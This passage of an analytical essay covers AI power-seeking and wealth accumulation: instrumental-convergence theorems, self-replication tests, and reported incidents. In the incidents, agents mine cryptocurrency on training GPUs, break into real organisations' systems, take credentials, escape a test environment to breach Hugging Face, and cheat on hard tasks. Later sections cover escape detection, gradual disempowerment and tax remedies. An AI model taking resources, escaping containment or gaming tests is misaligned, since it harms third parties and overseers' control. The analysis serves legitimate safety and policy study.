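| Reward for shutdown | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | Shut down |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | Stay on |
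| 5 | 1 | 10 | Stay on |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

A patient agent that plans perfectly stays on under four of the six goals. The count is the same for any three different numbers, which is what Turner and colleagues mean when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. The agent stays on because more of the possible outcomes can be reached that way, and it doesn't need to fear death or love money to do so.

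The theorem makes several strong assumptions. The agent must plan optimally, and the larger set of options in its world must contain something like a copy of the smaller one. The agent must also care about more than its next step, since otherwise it gains nothing from keeping later options open. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

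Under the same definition of power, restraint can also give an agent more power. Suppose the shop agent can reach two outcomes if it leaves the operator's 500 dollars alone, and five if it takes the money. If the operator catches it, she shuts it down. With random rewards, the agent's power is 0.67 if it leaves the money, 0.83 if it takes the money and isn't caught, and 0.5 if it is caught. Taking the money gives it more power on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 50%.

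### Objections to predicting behaviour from the theorem

The most obvious objection is that developers don't choose goals at random. Four of the six goals in the table favour staying on, but a developer trains the agent towards particular goals and may well succeed in giving it one of the other two. Neither this count nor a theorem about all possible goals can show which goals training tends to produce, so that has to be learned by studying the training itself.

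In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and asks what a rational agent would then do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or keep more options open. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Money often keeps options open, so the shop agent might take it for that reason, but only where it has that effect.

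Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim has some truth in it but may not predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. The shop agent's options are hard to rank in this way. It could rent a server with the 500 dollars in its own wallet, or it could stay honest, in which case the operator might give it a budget of 5,000 dollars next year. Each choice opens possibilities that the other closes, so the goal of seeking power doesn't determine which one the agent should pick.

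David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), he raises five challenges to theorems of this kind. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he argues that predictions of catastrophe need a very strong version of the thesis, in which agents don't just find power useful but pursue it so far that they disempower humanity. He finds that none of the leading defences establishes that version.

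These objections weaken forecasts of catastrophe more than they weaken worries about a missing 500 dollars. An agent could take the money simply because it was stuck on a task, the money would help, and nothing in its training stopped it. There is now some evidence on whether agents do such things.

### Tests of earning, renting and copying

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, getting a copy to run on that computing power, and keeping access to it. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies use.

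According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled with the later stages of running copies and keeping them running.

A model that can complete each task separately may still fail at the whole job. If it had to complete four stages in a row and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The tests also simplified the real tasks, and the institute thought models at the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being prompted to.

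Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so the order in which models gained the skills may be more useful than the percentages. An agent that can get money and a server but can't keep copies running is dangerous mainly to whoever owns the money and the server.

Agents also have more chances to use these skills. The institute studied more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI systems and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connections let agents make transactions, such as asset transfers, instead of only reading data.

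### Computing and credentials that nobody gave them

Stolen resources lower an agent's break-even point. If the 45-dollar agent runs its model on somebody else's machines, its own costs may fall to 5 dollars a day or to nothing, with the victim paying the rest. Neither its rivals' prices nor a lack of customers will then stop it.

An early case involved ROME, a coding agent being trained by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the cloud firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, the team compared their times with the training logs and found that the agent had started the activity. It had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining, though no one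 had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to warnings about convergent instrumental goals. The link is natural, but mined coins help an agent only if they reach a wallet it can use and it has something to buy. ROME's developers, who paid for the computing, had trained it on code from about a million software projects. Criminals often hijack servers for mining, so ROME might have learned to mine from examples, without any plan for the coins.

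*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes hacking tests in which Anthropic told Claude models to break into fictional systems and said they had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and in some runs the models took credentials.

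In one run, the model needed a phone number to open an account. It tried several ways to get money for one and failed, then stopped looking for money once it found a free workaround. This is a small but clear example of instrumental convergence, since the model's task had nothing to do with money, but it began looking for some within a few steps.

Anthropic saw no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models mostly believed that the real systems were part of the exercise, although one kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic acknowledges that six runs are too few to show that newer models behave better. The rate of one in 23,500 doesn't apply to ordinary use, because these models had instructions to attack and ran without the usual safeguards. In a follow-up, Anthropic announced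 an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and mentioned a separate incident in tests by the UK institute.

OpenAI's incident was much larger and is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. In July 2026, its agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems.

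OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of this to agents that were trying to cheat on a hard test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents found ways to share discoveries, which in effect pooled the computing power of separate runs. Some drifted from their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group later.

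Of all the cases, this one comes closest to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. But the agents' training offers a more specific explanation than the theorem does. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. The search for access wasn't useful by the agents' own standards, since most already had the right answer and the extra work didn't improve their scores.

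The 93% figure suggests that agents seek extra resources mainly when they are stuck. If so, the risk depends on the goal as well as on the model. An agent buying 20 kettles on a 500-dollar budget can finish its task and stop, but one told to make as much profit as possible never finishes and can always use more money.

| Case | Setting | What the agents took | Why, as far as anyone knows | Who noticed |
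|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training on coding tasks | Graphics processors for mining | Unclear; its tasks didn't call for it | Cloud firewall |
| Claude models | Hacking tests, 6 of 141,006 runs | Credentials and data | They mostly took real systems for part of the test | Anthropic, in a later review |
| OpenAI agents | Hacking tests, July 2026 | Credentials, data and control of servers | To cheat on tasks they couldn't solve | Hugging Face and OpenAI |

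None of these agents is known to have obtained money it could keep. All of them were in training or testing, where safeguards are often weaker and people check more closely afterwards what the agents did. Agents used in ordinary companies may do this less often, but their operators are also less likely to review as many as 141,006 runs.

### The EU inquiries

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents have become an early test of the European Union's AI Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the European Commission was assessing both companies' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up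 to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. According to Stanciuc's article, the Commission would probably answer that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies can reasonably call the tests research, but an exemption for experiments makes most sense when the experiments stay in the laboratory, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

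Any fine would fall on the developer, which can change how it trains and contains its models.

### What stands in the way

**Payment and identity checks.** Wallets are limited in where they can spend, and many websites also try to keep automated accounts out. Qu and colleagues regard this exclusion by websites as a major barrier to long-term independence. Claude's search for a phone number shows that a simple check can slow an agent down, but also that the agent may find another route. A human helper weakens these checks much more, because a person can open the account and let the agent use it.

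**Hosting and model providers.** A self-funding agent usually depends on at least two companies that can cut it off, one that rents it a server and one that supplies its model. It could avoid the model company by running an open model on a rented machine with a suitable processor. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $48 a day, slightly more than the $45 it needed before and six times the $8 its rivals might soon pay.

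**Detection.** According to Qu and colleagues, a self-copying agent survives only if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. If an agent has ten copies on stolen servers and owners find each one after ten days on average, it loses about one copy a day and has to replace it. Halving the detection time doubles the number of replacements it needs each day. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the company's security alert came 11 days later, on 19 July, so detection could be much faster. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a host that learns to recognise one may find many others.

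An honest self-funding agent has to compete with agents whose operators can borrow, sign contracts and cover losses in a bad month. If both use the same model and charge the same price, a customer has little reason to pick the self-funding agent, which can't be sued.

An agent with a human partner avoids most of these obstacles. The partner passes the identity checks, rents the server and takes a share of the earnings, as Ayrey or a Conway customer could. Such partnerships are therefore more likely to succeed than agents that escape human control on their own. A victim can also take the human partner to court.

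## What happens if AI systems lawfully accumulate wealth

If legislators let AI systems hold property, or allow AI-managed companies with no human owner, AI could come to hold a large share of the world's wealth without breaking any rule. An AI agent that takes money without permission has to hide it from an owner who wants it back, but lawful savings can compound openly for as long as the law allows.

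### How long it would take to reach half

Suppose AI-held wealth, meaning whatever belongs to AI systems or to AI-managed entities without human owners, starts as a share s of all wealth and grows at a yearly rate a. Human wealth is the rest and grows at a rate h. If total wealth today is 1, then after t years the AI-held part is s(1 + a)^t and the human part is (1 − s)(1 + h)^t. AI-held wealth reaches half the total when the two parts are equal, which means that

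((1 + a) / (1 + h))^t = (1 − s) / s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of years:

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + a) / (1 + h))

Suppose AI systems start with 0.1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while human wealth grows by 4%. AI systems would then hold half of all wealth after ln(999) / ln(1.10/1.04), or about 123 years. If AI-held wealth grew by 30% a year instead, this would take about 31 years.

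AI systems could also come to hold half of all wealth without being better investors. Suppose everyone earns 6% a year, but people spend half of their return while AI systems save all of theirs. Human wealth then grows by 3% a year and AI-held wealth by 6%, and AI systems reach half after about 241 years.

| AI-held share at the start | AI growth | Human growth | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
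| 0.1% | 10% | 4% | 123 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 4% | 31 |
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 82 |
| One trillionth | 30% | 4% | 124 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 3% | 241 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 3% | 715 |

The starting share matters little. If the world's wealth is about 500 trillion dollars, the 500 dollars in the shop agent's secret wallet is one trillionth of it. At 30% a year, even that sum would grow to half of the world's wealth in 124 years.

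The gap between the growth rates matters far more. In the last row, everyone earns 6% again, but the AI systems spend a third of their return on computing for their own purposes. This alone lengthens the time from 241 years to 715. If they spent half, as people do, their share would never grow.

The least believable assumption is that an unusually high return lasts for decades. In the 30% case, AI-held wealth has to grow more than 3,000-fold in 31 years. A small investor may find enough bargains to earn 30%, but an investor that owns half the world's wealth can't do much better than the world economy. If the economy grew that fast, people who owned shares in it would gain too.

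The equal-return case is also weak because it treats all people as a single saver who spends half its returns. Some rich families and endowments reinvest nearly everything. If 1% of human wealth grew at the full 6%, it would start about ten times as large as the AI-held wealth and stay that way. The AI share would then level off at about 9%. Ordinary households would still end up with a tiny share, but mostly because these families and endowments reinvested more than they did.

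Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a more dramatic result but give no date for it. They describe a "dual" economy in which people and autonomous AI systems both accumulate machines and buildings. As long as the AI systems respect human property, the AI systems' share of this capital tends towards 100%. But people's capital stays in a slow-growing human economy, alongside human workers. If people could invest in the AI economy instead, h would move closer to a. Growiec and colleagues point out that income going to autonomous AI is lost to households in the same way as income going to foreign owners.

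### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy and the state even if no AI system ever sought power. It argues that these institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Firms and states also can't function without people, which the paper suggests may matter more, though it is less visible.

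In the United States, pay for work is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff, or has people check every AI decision, will lose business to rivals that don't. People also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do. Once wages disappear, most people lose their main way of influencing what the economy produces.

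States depend on people for taxes, and for soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Suppose 60 of every 100 dollars in tax come from wages. If bad schools make workers 10% less productive, the government loses about 6 dollars. If wages supply only 5 of the 100 dollars, the same bad schools cost it 50 cents. Its leaders may still care about children, but they would have much less financial reason to. Automated security forces would remove another check on the government, since they could detect a protest early and would follow orders to break it up.

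Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer, but a growing part of the economy serves AI systems' purposes. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Korinek's model of humans and machines produces this second outcome when machines own the land.

The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. These two countries therefore fit relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Norway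 fits neither, because it was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive a change in who pays for them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organising, striking or voting for someone who promises to stop it. There is already some resistance to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

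Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that didn't. Both pressures are real, but they don't mean that resistance must fail. Opposition is likely to achieve more early than late, because a strike works while employers still need workers.

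### Wealth that AI owns and wealth that it directs

Kulveit and colleagues mention only in passing that some AI systems might "effectively own themselves". Most of their argument would hold even if people owned every AI system. Firms would still stop needing workers when AI became cheaper, and governments would still stop needing wage-earners when most of their revenue came from a few companies' profits.

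If people own the AI systems and receive the profits, they will keep buying things, and firms will keep making what people, or at least richer people, want. This no longer holds if AI systems own the profits, or if AI managers reinvest them every year for owners who never step in.

Those owners can still order a payout or replace the manager, but nobody can do that with money an AI system owns. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without AI ownership, but AI ownership would make it much harder to reverse.

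Ownership records wouldn't reveal the problem early on. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. They also want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI company leaders began arguing publicly about how much authority AI should have. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

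Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions than AI.

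Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. Neither named Anthropic.

Amodei responded the day the report appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes AI that governs society, and distinguished it from AI that completes a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin,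 2026). Axios stood by its story, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less than they sound, and that seems right. Altman and Amodei both say people should stay in control while selling systems that take over more and more work.

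Amodei's distinction is less useful for capital than for a car. Choosing investments for one pension fund is a task, but if AI agents chose them for nearly every fund, they would in effect decide which factories, homes and power stations get built, even though no government had given them that power.

### Can ownership protect people?

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) rejects a common reply to fears of disempowerment, which is that people will own the capital and live off the returns. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, Millidge's counterexample is England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its head start.

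The comparison with landowners is less bleak than it sounds, because many of them stayed rich. They fell behind partly because the growth was in factories rather than land, whereas people who own shares in AI companies are invested in the industry that is growing. A bigger problem is that most people own very few shares. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for share ownership in the United States is above 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution.

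Arbel and colleagues defend human-owned AI companies on similar grounds. They argue that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate. They add that a human owner has no natural wish to let an AI manager use the company's assets for its own aims. This holds as long as owners pay attention. But the argument about voting assumes part of what Kulveit and colleagues dispute, since they expect elections to matter less once governments no longer need citizens.

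Secure property rights for AI systems might also protect people directly. An AI system with large savings has a reason to support courts that enforce property rights, and the same courts protect people's homes and pensions. Salib and Goldstein's safety case for AI rights relies on similar reasoning. But the protection lasts only while AI systems benefit from it. Growiec and colleagues consider a later stage in which sufficiently capable AI ignores human property rights.

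Secure title also doesn't stop prices from rising. Suppose a pensioner has a guaranteed income of 20,000 dollars a year and spends 12,000 of it on rent and electricity. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until those bills triple to 36,000, she can't pay them, even though her pension hasn't been cut. Someone who owns a house with solar panels is much safer.

### Four remedies

The main proposals work on different parts of the formula.

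| Remedy | What it changes | How owners or AI systems might avoid it | Does it limit wealth that AI directs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory human ownership | Keeps AI-held wealth at zero in law | Owners in name only; companies that own each other | No |
| Limits on retained earnings | Lowers a | Splitting into many entities; disguising savings as costs | Yes, to the extent that it forces money out |
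| Taxes on AI income | Lowers a; raises h if people save the proceeds | Moving abroad; hiding profits | Partly |
| Social wealth fund | Raises h and spreads it more widely | Political control of the fund | Only if the fund uses its votes |

Compulsory human ownership is the simplest remedy, and Delaware's draft bill more or less adopts it by giving every AIC a single member. Such ownership ensures that someone can withdraw the money but doesn't require them to.

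A limit on retained earnings works even when there is no owner, if the law names someone to receive the money. US private foundations, for example, generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. An AI-managed entity that earned 6% under the same rule would grow by about 1% a year, and its share of all wealth would shrink.

Taxes need to be high to have the same effect. The lowest rate that stops the AI share from growing is 1 − h/a, where h and a are the growth rates of human and AI-held wealth. This rate is 50% in the equal-return case, 60% when AI-held wealth grows by 10% and human wealth by 4%, and 87% when AI-held wealth grows by 30%. A lower tax only slows the growth of the AI share. A 25% tax, for instance, reduces a 10% return to 7.5%, and AI systems hold half of all wealth after 209 years instead of 123.

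What governments tax also matters. *Position* favours a token tax, which charges for the text that AI models process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Growiec and colleagues agree that taxing AI services could reduce inequality in the short run, because few people own them, but they expect such a tax to raise very little over time. Software can run on any suitable computer, so once AI can do every essential task, computers and robots become the scarce part and earn nearly all the income. A 10% tax on AI services would raise 3% of national income if those services made up 30% of it, but only 0.2% if their share fell to 2%.

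Growiec and colleagues therefore prefer taxes on capital, including computers and robots, or what they call universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income. Capital taxes are hard for one country to enforce because owners can move their assets abroad. Universal basic capital avoids some of this problem, but ownership would become concentrated again if people could sell their shares or acquire other people's.

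A social wealth fund is one way to provide basic capital. The government buys or receives shares in companies and pays citizens a dividend, as Alaska's fund does with oil money. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an older essay in which Altman makes a similar proposal, to tax capital instead of labour and distribute ownership to citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution through the state can create a new dependence. A government gains power over people when it provides most of their income instead of relying on their taxes. This is a good reason to give people shares in their own names, which courts can protect more easily than a payment that a minister sets each year. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI ownership and taxes on AI revenue mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around such rules as the rules cost them more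 profit.

### Factor-origin accounting

Taxing AI income requires knowing which income AI earned. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this. Each AI agent or robot above a certain size would get a digital passport recording its owner, where it operates and what it does. A ledger would then divide the value of each piece of work between people, AI, robots, data and ordinary capital. The company that benefits would pay the tax, so the agents and robots would not need legal personhood.

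In the paper's example, a delivery firm replaces 70 of its 100 workers with AI dispatchers and delivery robots, and adds $1,000,000 of value in a month. The ledger credits 25% of this to AI and 30% to robots, a total of $550,000. After $50,000 in allowed costs is deducted, the taxable amount is $500,000.

The tax rate starts at 12%. It rises 5.6 points because the firm replaced so many workers, then falls 3 points for retraining some of them and 2 for safer deliveries. At the final rate of 12.6%, the firm owes 63,000 dollars. Of this, 25,200 funds lower payroll taxes for the remaining workers, and 37,800 goes into a public wealth fund that pays dividends to citizens.

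Splitting the value is the hardest step. Suppose a courier and an AI dispatcher together complete deliveries worth 100 dollars, and neither could complete any alone. Losing either one would cost the firm the full 100 dollars, so each seems to have produced everything. One method that Syed and colleagues suggest, the Shapley value, averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join. Here it gives them 50 dollars each. This split is a fair convention, but no measurement could show that the dispatcher earned 50 dollars rather than 70, and the company's tax bill depends on that figure.

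Syed and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that firms might label job cuts as help for workers or route their agents through tax havens. Their simulation results are qualitative, so they don't show how much revenue the system would raise.

The proposed rate would do little to stop AI-held wealth from growing. If the 12.6% levy applied to an entire 10% return, AI systems would hold half of all wealth after 155 years instead of 123. The levy also falls on whoever the passport names as the owner, so an AI-managed entity with no human owner would be taxed only if it counted as a taxpayer itself, and an unregistered agent with its own wallet would pay nothing.
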